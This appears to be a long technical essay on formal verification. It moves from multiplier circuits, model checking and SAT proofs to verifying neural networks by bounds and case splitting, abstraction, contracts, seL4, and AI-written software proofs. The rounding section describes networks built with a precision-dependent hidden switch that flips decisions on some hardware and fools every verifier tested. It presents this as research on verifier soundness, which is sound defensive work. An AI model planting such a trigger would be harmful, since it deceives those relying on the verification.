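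*Toward Verifying Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* (Beame and Liew, 2019) cites algebraic work from 2016 that verified 64-bit multipliers in under 10 minutes and 128-bit ones in under two hours. Kaufmann (2020) combined algebra with another kind of solver to verify multipliers with 2,048-bit inputs automatically. *VeSCMul* (Temel, 2024) describes an Intel tool that can verify designs with 64-bit operands in seconds. A 64-bit multiplier has about 10^22 times as many input pairs as Dijkstra's. The main obstacle for algebraic methods now is the size of the numbers in the formulas. According to Hofstadler and Kaufmann (2026), the specification of a 64-bit multiplier has coefficients up to 2^127, which are too large for a processor to handle in one step.

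### Computing every reachable state

A multiplier produces an answer and stops, but most systems keep moving from one state to another, and engineers want to know whether such a system can ever reach a bad state. Model checking answers this by computing every state the system can reach. Early model checkers listed these states in a table, which soon outgrew the computer's memory because the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components. This problem is known as state explosion.

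Symbolic model checking stores a set of states as a single decision diagram. A second diagram describes the system's possible steps, using one group of bits for the current state and another for the next. The program begins with the set of starting states, computes every state that a single step can reach from it, and adds these to the set. It repeats this until a round adds nothing new, which it detects by comparing the diagrams from before and after the round. The process must end because the set only grows and the number of states is finite. If the final set contains no bad state, the system is safe however long it runs.

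For example, suppose a 64-bit register starts with every bit at 0, and each step can flip any two bits. After one round, the set contains the starting state and every state with exactly two 1s. After k rounds, it contains every state with an even number of 1s up to 2k. The 32nd round completes the set of all 2^63 (about 9 × 10^18) states with an even number of 1s, and the 33rd adds nothing. The diagram for this set is the parity diagram with its two answers swapped, so it has 127 decision nodes. The program has now proved in 33 rounds that the register never holds an odd number of 1s.

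*Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) tested the method on simple processor pipelines. Each pipeline read two of four registers, combined their contents and wrote the result to a register, while later instructions were under way. In the simplest version, the only operation was XOR, and the test checked that the destination register ended up with the XOR of the two source registers unless the pipeline stalled. With 8-bit registers, the diagram of possible steps had 42,000 nodes, and the check took about 22 minutes on a Sun 3/60 workstation.

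Burch and colleagues' paper, subtitled *10^20 States and Beyond*, describes a pipeline with 12-bit registers and about 1.5 × 10^29 reachable states. Programs that listed states one at a time could handle at most about 10^8. The diagram representing the pipeline's possible steps grew only in proportion to the width of the registers, because few signals pass from one bit position to the next. Addition, for example, passes a single carry bit. Burch and colleagues warned that the diagrams would quickly become unmanageable if the pipeline could also multiply, or shift a number by a variable distance.

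### Learning from failed branches

*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) says that hardware verification has largely moved to SAT solvers because decision diagrams handle complex arithmetic poorly. A SAT solver takes a list of conditions, called clauses, and looks for an assignment of 0s and 1s to bits that satisfies them all. Each clause requires at least one of several bits to have a stated value. To verify a property, an engineer writes clauses that only a counterexample could satisfy. If the solver proves that no assignment satisfies them, the property holds.

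Mathematicians have used the same programs to settle open problems. One was whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. The numbers from 1 to 7,825 alone can be coloured in 2^7825 ways, or about 4 × 10^2355. For a solver, each triple that satisfies the equation becomes two clauses, one requiring at least one red number and the other at least one blue.

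The solver guesses colours one at a time and works out what each guess forces. If two numbers in a triple are red, the third has to be blue. Suppose the solver has coloured thousands of numbers, among them 5,180 and 5,865 red and 625 and 7,800 blue. Since 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825², the number 7,825 has to be blue. But 625² + 7,800² is also 7,825², so 7,825 also has to be red, and this branch of the search fails.

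A simple search would undo its latest guess and might then run into the same contradiction many times. A modern solver traces the contradiction back to its causes and finds that the colours of those four numbers are enough to produce it. It then adds a clause that forbids this combination for the rest of the search. The new clause excludes a sixteenth of all colourings, more than 10^2354 of them. It follows from two of the original clauses, so a record of the clauses the solver adds can serve as a proof for another program to check.

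Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that a valid colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. They first dropped any triple containing a number that belongs to no other triple, since that number can take whichever colour the triple needs. Repeating this left 3,745 numbers to colour. Swapping red and blue throughout a valid colouring keeps it valid, so they also fixed the colour of 2,520, the number that occurs in the most triples.

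They then split the problem into a million cases and solved them on 800 processor cores in about two days. The total was about 35,000 hours of processor time. They had estimated that the program's standard method of choosing which number to split on would take 300,000 hours, so the processor time depended heavily on the order of the splits.

Anyone can check a valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 in about a second, but the proof that none exists for 7,825 takes almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which others can regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours and check it in another 16,000. Later in 2016, *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* used a formally verified checker to confirm that all of the proof's million cases fail and that together they cover every colouring. The checking took 2,608 days of processor time.

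The 200-terabyte proof has only about 2 × 10^14 bytes, far fewer than the 4 × 10^2355 colourings. But Heule and colleagues say that to a person it is "a giant heap of random information". They found a partial explanation for the result. Every valid colouring of the numbers from 1 to 7,824 gives 5,180 and 5,865 one colour and gives 625 and 7,800 the other, which leaves no colour for 7,825. The case analysis shows that those four numbers must be coloured this way, but not in a form a person can follow.

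### Intel's execution engines

Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) trace Intel's interest in verifying arithmetic circuits to 1994, when its Pentium processor turned out to make errors in division. For years the company used proofs to supplement testing. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes how formal verification became the main way of checking the Core i7's execution cluster, the part of each processor core that carries out the computation for more than 2,700 kinds of internal instruction.

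The cluster, like Dijkstra's multiplier, had too many possible inputs to test them all. A single instruction that combines two 80-bit numbers has 2^160, or about 1.5 × 10^48, possible inputs. A simulation of the full chip ran at two or three clock cycles per second, while the finished processor ran at 2.66 billion. All the simulation a large server farm performed before manufacture therefore covered no more than a few minutes of the real chip's running time.

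The team kept some early tests but dropped the most demanding kind, in which engineers list interesting situations and run random inputs until most of those situations have occurred. They relied mainly on symbolic simulation. In an ordinary simulation each wire carries a 0 or a 1, but in a symbolic one it can carry a decision diagram that gives its value for every possible input, so a single run covers all inputs. This worked directly for most instructions, but multiplication and division were too complex, so the engineers had to split them into stages and verify each stage separately.

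The project took about 20 person-years, with a team the size of a typical testing team or slightly larger. Three bugs in the cluster reached the manufactured chips, fewer than in any other cluster of the design. One escaped because a specification was incomplete. Another was in logic that the team had not yet verified. The third was in a communication protocol that the cluster followed correctly but that gave the wrong result. Tests of the full chip caught two more bugs that the verification team had missed, one because of an outdated specification and the other because of unfinished work. Kaivola and colleagues found no bug that had escaped because of a fault in the proof method.

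### Where the explosion returns

A counting argument like Yao's proves that most functions have no small decision diagram. In a diagram with a million nodes over 64 bits, each node takes about 46 bits to describe: 6 for the bit it tests and 20 for each of the two nodes it leads to. So of the 2^(2^64) functions of 64 bits, at most about 2^(46 million) have a diagram that small. Symbolic methods succeed because the circuits people design compute very unusual functions.

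A tool may miss useful structure in a problem. Beame and Liew report that in 2016 no known technique could take a multiplier circuit as a list of clauses and prove that a × b = b × a for numbers longer than 16 bits. Computing time seemed to grow almost exponentially with the length of the numbers, and the SAT researcher Armin Biere conjectured that every proof of the kind these solvers produce had to be exponentially long. Beame and Liew disproved this for the most widely used multiplier designs by constructing much shorter proofs. Solvers had failed to find these proofs, so a solver running out of time is only weak evidence that a problem has no manageable proof.

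Solvers still often run out of time. Giacobbe and colleagues note that even small circuit modules can take days to verify, or never finish. OpenAI and Anthropic published subexponential algorithms for the version of SAT called 3-SAT in October 2026, but no known method solves every SAT problem in polynomial time. Engineers often check only a limited number of steps, which can miss later failures, or they replace the system with a simpler model and refine it where it is too crude.

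Giacobbe and colleagues reduced the work differently, by training small neural networks to supply part of the proof. To prove that a system never produces some event infinitely often, it is enough to find a score that never rises from one state to the next, falls each time the event occurs, and can't fall forever. They trained a network on random runs of the system to compute such a score, then had a solver check the first two conditions for every possible step. If the solver found a step that broke either condition, they added it to the training data and tried again. On 194 hardware problems, the method completed on average 11% more tasks than the leading commercial tool for any time limit under five hours. Each success also includes a proof about a neural network, since the solver has shown that the network's scores meet both conditions on every step the system can take.

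Larger networks lack some of the structure that makes circuits manageable. In the pipelines that Burch and colleagues checked, only a few signals passed between neighbouring bit positions. But each neuron in a VerticalCAS network typically depends on every neuron in the previous layer, so a decision diagram over the network's individual bits would probably be far too large to build.

But these networks are in one way easier to analyze than general arithmetic circuits, because their weights are fixed. Every multiplication therefore has one constant factor, which makes it much easier to reason about than a product of two unknowns, and all the arithmetic between one ReLU and the next is linear. Verifiers for ReLU networks use this by working with whole numerical ranges and splitting into cases only where a ReLU could be either active or inactive. Language models benefit less, because they also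 multiply computed values by one another.

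## Verifying a network by computing bounds and splitting cases

The leading tools for verifying neural networks compute a range that is certain to contain the output for every input in a region. If the range is too wide to show whether the property holds, they split the problem into cases and compute a narrower range for each. A network with two ReLUs is small enough to verify this way by hand.

A small example network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons, h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1). The output is y = h2 − h1, and the property to verify is that y is at least 0.5 for every input. Since x1 and x2 can be any real numbers in their ranges, there are infinitely many possible inputs, and no finite number of tests could prove the property.

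### A proof by hand

The simplest way to compute bounds is interval arithmetic, which carries a lowest and a highest value through each step. Here x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h1 lies between 0 and 1. The second ReLU's input, x1 + x2 + 1, lies between 1 and 3, so that ReLU is always active and h2 has the same bounds. The lowest possible h2 minus the highest possible h1 is 0, which proves that y is at least 0 but not that it is at least 0.5.

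The bound is weak because it combines values that can't occur together. h1 equals 1 only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, and h2 equals 1 only when both inputs are 0. Interval arithmetic computes a separate range for each neuron and doesn't account for the fact that both depend on the same inputs.

The verifier now splits on the first ReLU, the only one that could be in either state. If it is active, h1 is x1 − x2 and y = 2x2 + 1, which is at least 1. If it is inactive, h1 is 0 and y = x1 + x2 + 1, which is also at least 1. Every input falls into one of these two cases, so checking both proves the property for all inputs.

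The verifier could also have split the inputs. If it had cut the square of possible inputs into four smaller squares, interval arithmetic alone would have given y ≥ 0.5 on each. Splitting inputs works well for controllers with a few inputs, but halving the range of every input for a small colour image, which has 3,072 inputs, would produce 2^3072 boxes. PyRAT, which took third place in the 2026 verification competition, can split inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

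### Linear bounds

A tighter method describes each neuron by a formula in the inputs, so it accounts for how the neurons vary together. An unstable ReLU complicates this because its graph bends at zero, so the verifier encloses the graph between straight lines. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, ReLU(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the line that joins 0 at z = l to u at z = u.

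In the example, l is −1 and u is 1, so h1 is at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Substituting this for h1 gives y ≥ 0.5 + 0.5x1 + 1.5x2, which is never below 0.5. That is exactly the minimum the property requires, so linear bounds prove it without any splitting. In fact y is always at least 0.9, but these bounds can't prove that, and the verifier would need to split cases to do so.

Running the network on any single input gives an upper limit on the minimum. With both inputs at 0, y is 1, so the minimum is between 0.5 and 1. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) computes both limits for each case. Its program can stop when the lower limit proves the property or when it finds an input that violates the property. Otherwise it continues until the two limits are close enough to show how large the safety margin is.

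For the line below the ReLU, any slope between 0 and 1 is valid. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the last several competitions, adjusts this slope separately for each unstable neuron to tighten the bound. A poor slope makes the bound weaker but not false, so the program can improve the slopes by trial without risking a false proof.

The advantage of linear bounds over intervals grows with depth, because each layer widens ranges that are already too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, replaced some of the linear bounds inside digit-recognition networks with intervals. This moved the final bounds by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons, and by up to 792 in one with six layers.

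### Unstable neurons and the number of cases

A network with N ReLUs has up to 2^N activation patterns, but a verifier only has to split on the U ReLUs that are unstable, which gives at most 2^U cases. In the example, N is 2 and U is 1. If the property covered only inputs with x1 at least 0.5 and x2 at most 0.2, x1 − x2 would always be positive and U would be 0. So U depends on the region the property covers as well as on the network. It also depends on how tight the bounds are, since loose bounds can make a ReLU look unstable when it never changes state.

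*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 are unstable. Counting only the unstable neurons lowers the limit from about 10^1,880 patterns to between 10^241 and 10^482 cases. No computer could work through even 10^241 cases one at a time.

Verifiers use a procedure called branch and bound to settle most cases early. The verifier picks an unstable neuron, splits the problem into an active and an inactive case, and computes new bounds for each. If the bounds prove the property in one case, the verifier drops it. Otherwise it splits that case again. With 800 unstable neurons, proving the property in a case reached after ten splits settles 2^790 combinations at once.

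If a case is still undecided when no unstable neurons remain, the network is linear there and the verifier can find its exact minimum. The method is therefore complete, given enough time. In the worst case that time grows exponentially with U, as expected for an NP-complete problem. Some verifiers instead give the whole problem to general optimisation software, with one yes/no variable for each unstable neuron. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the running time of this approach grew exponentially with the number of these variables.

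Many combinations of states can't occur. Hanin and Rolnick's estimate from the first section, N^n/n! patterns for N ReLUs and n inputs, gives about 2 × 10^10 for a drone network with 300 ReLUs and five inputs, against a maximum of 2 × 10^90. In their 2019 experiments, the number of patterns stayed far below the maximum even when they trained networks to memorise data, which should increase it. Image networks have too many inputs for the estimate to help, so their verifiers depend on small input regions and on closing cases early.

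The order of the splits matters here, as it did in the colouring problem. In the toy network from Swisa and Katz, the first neuron is inactive only if x1 is at most 0, and the second neuron is then inactive too. A verifier that starts with the first neuron therefore has nothing left to split in the inactive case. If it starts with the second neuron, the first is still undecided in the inactive case.

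Verifiers for large networks have often skipped this kind of inference, because recomputing the bounds of every neuron after every split takes too long. Zhou and colleagues describe a faster method in *Clip-and-Verify*. It uses each new constraint to shrink the box of possible inputs, just as the split above shrank the range of x1, and then re-evaluates formulas that the verifier has already stored for each neuron. In their example network, this takes about 0.3 seconds per case, while a full recomputation can take 10 seconds.

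On some problems, the method reduced the number of cases by 96%. If every split doubled the number of cases, five more splits would more than undo that reduction. Improvements of this size let verifiers handle somewhat harder problems, but they don't remove the exponential growth.

Verifiers can also reuse closed cases to shorten the rest of the search, much as SAT solvers reuse failed branches. Suppose a verifier has proved that the property holds whenever neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that turns this result into a constraint excluding that combination everywhere else in the search. The program also checks whether the proof needed both neurons. If neuron 3 alone was enough, the constraint excludes twice as many combinations.

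### Agarwal's 32-neuron network

Agarwal supports the trilemma with an experiment on a network that has two inputs, one layer of 32 ReLUs and one output. Agarwal trained it to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1, then tried to verify this with interval arithmetic. This proved the property on a box covering 49% of the region. It was inconclusive on larger boxes, and its lower bound on the output over the whole region was only 0.0002. Agarwal presents this shortfall as the gap implied by the impossibility theorem.

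However, an exact check of this network involves few cases. Each ReLU switches between its two states along a straight line in the plane of inputs. A new line that crosses k earlier lines adds at most k + 1 pieces, so 32 lines cut the plane into at most 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 pieces. The network therefore has at most 529 activation patterns, rather than 2^32 (about 4.3 billion).

Within each piece the network is linear, so its lowest value there is at a corner. Each corner is a point where two of the lines cross (at most 496), a point where a line meets the edge of the region (at most 64), or one of the region's four corners. So a complete verifier could find the exact minimum over the region's infinitely many inputs by running the network on at most 564 of them and taking the lowest output. The experiment shows only that interval arithmetic gives loose bounds.

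The property may be false for this network, which was wrong on 5% of a grid of test points. If any of those points lie in the region where the output should be at least 0.5, a sound verifier cannot certify the whole region.

Exact checks take much more computation as inputs are added. With five inputs, 32 ReLUs in one layer can divide the input space into as many as 242,825 pieces, and with 32 inputs, all 4.3 billion combinations of active and inactive ReLUs can occur.

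### Aircraft networks and the yearly competition

The drone networks that Katz and colleagues studied in 2017 belong to ACAS Xu, a system that has become a standard test for verifiers. It has 45 networks, each with five inputs that describe the two aircraft and five outputs that score the possible turn advisories. There are 186 checks, covering ten properties, some of which apply to all 45 networks and others to just one. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each.

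Competitors can use powerful graphics processors (GPUs), so better hardware accounts for part of the progress. Swisa and Katz used a single ordinary processor with 2 GB of memory and allowed an hour per check. They ran Marabou, the successor to the 2017 program, on 170 ACAS Xu checks and trained a small network to choose the splits. It proved the property in 105 checks, found a counterexample in 42 and ran out of time in 23. With three standard splitting rules, between 25 and 63 checks ran out of time, depending on the rule. On a modest computer, a complete verifier can still run out of time on networks with only 300 ReLUs.

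In the main part of the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 checks, proving 1,493 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,082. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools have converged on the same approach, computing linear bounds on a GPU and splitting cases. SobolBox, which treats networks as black boxes, came last of seven, and the organisers rejected 55 of its answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample.

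The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 checks on 467 networks, and α,β-CROWN won again. Ladner and colleagues report that second place went to vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that computes linear bounds but never splits, came ninth of thirteen.

The largest network in these competitions is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The properties to verify cover changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 numbers in an image. For networks of this size, memory becomes a problem as well as time, because standard verifiers keep all the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on one GPU.

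Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided this data between two GPUs. Their test network had 4,096 inputs connected to a single layer of 262,144 ReLUs by more than a billion weights. The property concerned changes of up to 0.01 in each input. Peak memory fell from 26.8 GB on one GPU to 13.5 GB on each of two. This method uses looser bounds in deeper networks, which caused the differences of up to 792.

A second method, which divides only the weights, gives the same bounds as a single GPU. With it, Vorobyov and Ilyushin proved a robustness property of a competition image classifier without splitting. But it saved no memory there, because the adjustable slopes took up more than 4 GB, while the weights took up only about 95 MB. The slopes take up more space when a verifier works on many cases at once. For a digit-recognition network with 1.5 MB of weights, they needed about 1.5 GB for a batch of 4,096 cases.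 Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested only two GPUs and report memory use, not running times, so their results don't show whether adding GPUs makes verification faster.

### Proofs that others can check

Other people would need a certificate to check one of vibecheck's proofs without trusting its code. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, describes how a verifier could produce one as it works. When a verifier closes a case, it has shown that no input satisfies a certain list of linear inequalities. By Farkas' lemma, one can then multiply some of these inequalities by positive numbers and add them to get an obvious contradiction.

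In the two-neuron example, a violation in the active case would need 2x2 + 1 ≤ 0.5, which simplifies to 2x2 ≤ −0.5. But x2 is never negative, so −x2 ≤ 0. Adding twice this inequality to 2x2 ≤ −0.5 gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false. In the inactive case, a violation would need x1 + x2 ≤ −0.5. Adding −x1 ≤ 0 and −x2 ≤ 0 gives the same contradiction.

The certificate therefore records the split on the first ReLU, the multipliers 1 and 2 for one case, and the multipliers 1, 1 and 1 for the other. It also needs a similar line showing that the second ReLU is always active. A checker only has to multiply and add fractions, which it can do without rounding.

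Gokavarapu proves that each contradiction needs at most one more inequality than there are variables. The certificate for a single case is therefore fairly short, and the total length depends mainly on how many cases the verifier closed. The competition doesn't yet require certificates for proofs, but Kaulen and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal.

### Rounding in deployed networks

Such a certificate describes the network in exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds its results. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use the sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 to show how much rounding can change a result. In 32-bit arithmetic, a computer that works from left to right gets 0, because it can't store 2^24 + 1 in that format and rounds it to 2^24. In 64-bit arithmetic it gets 1. The order of operations also matters, since a computer that subtracts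 2^24 from 2^24 before adding 1 gets 1 in both formats.

An attacker can use this kind of sum as a hidden switch. The sum is 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 on certain computers, and later layers can reverse the network's decisions whenever it is 0. A verifier that models only exact arithmetic misses this case. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behavior depends in this way on the precision or order of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them.

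Ordinary rounding errors are usually much smaller. In the two-neuron example, they stay below a millionth in 32-bit arithmetic, while the output exceeds the required 0.5 by at least 0.5. So an engineer who can bound the rounding error can use the verifier to prove a margin larger than that bound. Szász and colleagues show that interval arithmetic gives valid bounds for the deployed network if the computer performs its operations in a known, fixed order. Many systems that run calculations in parallel vary the order, and Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound for such systems. They suggest using fixed-point arithmetic instead, because its rounding error has a known limit.

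Rounding causes problems even without an attacker. In 2025 some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another, so the competition's organisers scored the tools twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. Under the looser rule, they counted 20 of the tool CORA's answers as wrong instead of 2, and 19 of NNV's instead of none. Since 2026, a counterexample that narrowly misses still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

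### What the proved properties cover

Most of the competition's properties concern local robustness, meaning that small changes to one input don't change the network's answer. One benchmark uses photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, each with 3,072 colour values. The property holds if the classification stays the same whenever each value changes by at most one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. About 3^3072, or 10^1466, digital images are within this range, so a proof covers far more images than there are atoms in the universe. But these images all look the same to a person, and the proof doesn't cover a second photograph of the same animal.

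Some properties cover much more varied situations. The ACAS Xu properties apply to wide ranges of aircraft encounters, and another benchmark requires a safety condition to hold for every state of a simple control system within set limits. But these networks have only a handful of inputs.

The photographs above come from a benchmark for transformers, the type of network behind language models. The benchmark contains two image classifiers with about 70,000 parameters each, which classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. gpt-oss-120b has more than a million times as many parameters as either classifier. Transformers also multiply computed values together and take exponentials of them. A ReLU becomes exactly linear once the verifier fixes its state, but products and exponentials remain curved however finely the verifier divides their ranges, so further splits tighten the bounds without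 making them exact.

With language, it is also hard to say which inputs a property should cover. The safeNLP benchmark starts from sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and generates rewordings of each. A language model converts every version into a point with 30 coordinates. The property holds if a small classifier with 128 ReLUs gives the right answer for every point in the smallest box that contains all the versions of a sentence. Verifiers have 20 seconds for each check. Even if a verifier proves the property, a new rewording may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the points.

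## Abstraction and composition, and the specifications they need

A lift serves 100 floors, with a call button on each. Its controller tracks which buttons have been pressed, the current floor, whether the door is open and whether the lift is moving, so it has 2^100 × 100 × 2 × 2, or about 5 × 10^32, possible states. An engineer wants to prove that the lift never moves with its door open. The controller opens the door only when the lift is still, and starts the lift only when the door is closed and someone has pressed a button.

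The engineer can ignore the buttons and floors and keep only the door and the motion, which leaves four states. This simpler model is an abstraction, which means it covers everything the real controller can do. Because the model has no buttons, it must allow the lift to start whenever the door is closed. From "closed and still", the model can reach "open and still" and "closed and moving", but no step leads from any of these states to "open and moving". The real lift therefore never moves with its door open, whichever buttons are pressed and whatever floor it is on.

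Suppose the engineer also wants to prove that the lift never starts unless someone has pressed a button. In the model, the lift can start at any time, so the model violates this property. But when the engineer tries the steps of the counterexample on the real controller, the lift stays where it is. The counterexample is therefore spurious, and arises only because the model leaves out the buttons. Adding one bit that records whether any button is pressed gives a model with eight states, which is enough for the proof.

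In counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a program builds a crude model of a system, checks it, and tests any counterexample on the real system. If the counterexample is spurious, the program adds detail to the model and checks the model again. This loop can still fail in practice if the model becomes too large to check before it is accurate enough.

### Merging neurons

The ranges and lines that verifiers use to enclose each ReLU are abstractions too. In 2010 Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella applied the full refinement loop to a network that predicted the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its six joints. The network had three hidden neurons with S-shaped activation functions. Pulina and Tacchella enclosed each curve in a series of boxes and used an existing solver to check whether the resulting model could give an output outside a safe range. If a counterexample was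 spurious, they narrowed the boxes and tried again.

They also added the spurious counterexamples to the training data, and the retrained network's outputs stayed closer to the safe range. The blog post *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* points out that repeated training was practical because the original network took only 0.64 seconds to train. It adds that a final step that clips every output to the safe range would guarantee the property without any verification of the network.

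Later methods shrink the network itself. For example, suppose a network has inputs x1 and x2 between 0 and 1 and three neurons, ReLU(2x1 − x2), ReLU(2x1 − 2x2) and ReLU(x1 − 2x2). Its output y is their sum, and we want to prove that y stays below 5.5. All three neurons are unstable, so splitting on all of them could produce up to eight cases.

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes how to merge neurons so that the network's output never decreases. In this example, the merged neuron takes the largest weight for each input, which is 2 for x1 and −1 for x2. The inputs are never negative, so ReLU(2x1 − x2) is at least as large as the output of each of the three neurons, and 3 × ReLU(2x1 − x2) is at least as large as y.

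The largest value of this one-neuron model is 6, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. That would prove y stays below 7, but it is too high to prove the limit of 5.5. The original network gives 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 at the same input, so the counterexample is spurious. Merging had doubled the third neuron's weight for x1, so the program refines the model by separating that neuron. The new model, 2 × ReLU(2x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1 − 2x2), never exceeds 5, which proves the property with two neurons and at most four cases.

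The savings can be much greater in larger networks. Cutting a model from 300 ReLUs to 100 reduces the maximum number of activation patterns from 2^300 to 2^100. But the program can merge only neurons that push the output in the same direction. If a neuron raises the output along one path and lowers it along another, the program first has to split it into copies, which can make the network up to four times as large before merging.

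Merged networks can also be very inaccurate. In an example from *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022), the original network outputs −6 for one input, while the merged network outputs 6 and a partly refined version outputs 1. If the property requires negative outputs, the partly refined version still violates it. A simple program restarts its search on a larger network after every refinement. The paper's method saves work by recording the regions that earlier rounds have settled.

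*Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) deletes some neurons and merges others, and uses each spurious counterexample to estimate which repairs would restore the most accuracy. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) adjusts the property along with the network, so the small network needs fewer refinements. Merging has still not replaced linear bounds and case splitting.

Someone who checks a proof about a merged network also needs evidence that the merging was valid. Elboher and colleagues therefore produce a two-part certificate. One part proves the property for the smaller, merged network, and the other proves that this network covers the behaviour of the original.

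### Contracts between parts

Compositional verification checks the parts of a system one at a time, keeping each in full detail. Suppose ten machines share a printer and each machine has 1,000 internal states. Together they have 1,000^10, or 10^30, joint states, but checking each machine separately involves only 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 states.

The machines take turns by passing a token, a message that allows its holder to print. The engineer wants to prove that two machines never print at once. No machine can guarantee this alone, so the engineer writes a contract that each must meet. Under this contract, a machine may print only while it holds a token, and it may never create one, so it loses the token when it passes it on.

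A program can check each machine against this contract by going through its 1,000 states and the messages it might receive in each. A short argument then covers the whole system. The system starts with one token and no machine can create another, so at most one machine can hold a token, and therefore print, at any time.

If the engineer leaves the rule against creating tokens out of the contract, all ten machines still pass their separate checks, but the argument about the whole system fails. The weaker contract would let a machine pass on the token and keep a copy, so two machines could print at once. The real machines may never do this. The counterexample arises because the contract leaves out a fact the property depends on, as did the lift model that had no buttons.

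Here the engineer can repair the contract by adding one rule, and there are still only 10,000 local states to check. In other systems, safety may depend on detailed relationships among the states of many parts, and a contract strong enough to express them could be as complicated as the system itself. The reduction from 10^30 to 10^4 therefore requires that each part can be checked with little information about the others.

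If machine A's contract guarantees proper behaviour only when B behaves properly, and B's only when A does, assuming that both behave properly is circular. The argument becomes valid if each machine's behaviour depends only on what the other did at earlier steps, because if both then behave properly at the start, they do so at every later step.

Engineers can also use a contract in place of a part they can't specify directly. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an aircraft that steers on the ground with the help of a vision network. The network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and nobody has a formula for which images show an aircraft left of the centre line. The paper therefore leaves the network out and analyses the rest of the system. Its method automatically finds the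 weakest contract that keeps the aircraft safe, which rules out only the network outputs that could lead to a violation.

In a toy version, the aircraft occupies one of five positions across a runway. It moves one position to the right if the network outputs "left of centre", one to the left if the network outputs "right of centre", and straight ahead if the network outputs "centre". The aircraft can leave the runway only by steering outwards from an edge. The weakest contract therefore rules out only two errors, "left of centre" at the right-hand edge and "right of centre" at the left-hand edge. Any network that avoids both keeps the aircraft on the runway, regardless of how many weights it has or how inaccurate it is elsewhere.

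This proof doesn't show that a particular network meets the contract in fog or low sun. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest using the contract to monitor the network during operation and to set requirements for its training and testing. They treat the whole network as one part, so they don't need to write contracts for parts inside it. Writing those would be difficult because a trained network, unlike a set of machines that engineers designed, doesn't come with documented internal parts.

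### A kernel and 123 libraries

Conventional software does come in parts, and engineers have proved properties of large programs. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs from interfering with each other. According to *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C code and a machine-checked proof that the code behaves exactly as specified for every input.

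The specification is a simpler model of the kernel. The seL4 team proved that whatever the C code does matches something the model can do, and that every operation preserves certain facts about the kernel's data. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a working day for each line of C. The original proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly.

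AI has since made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, which Anthropic's model Claude wrote in a project with the company Theorem. The project began with existing fuzz tests, programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs, one at a time, and check for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a statement about all inputs under 64 MB, of which there are more than 10^(150 million).

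The statement is that the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check programmers write into the code). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the project covered 239 tests and took a few weeks. A small program at the core of Rocq, an established proof checker, checked the proofs, so users don't have to trust Claude's reasoning.

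*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, an article from the Russian news site OpenNET (2026), puts the total length at about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. One, in the library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

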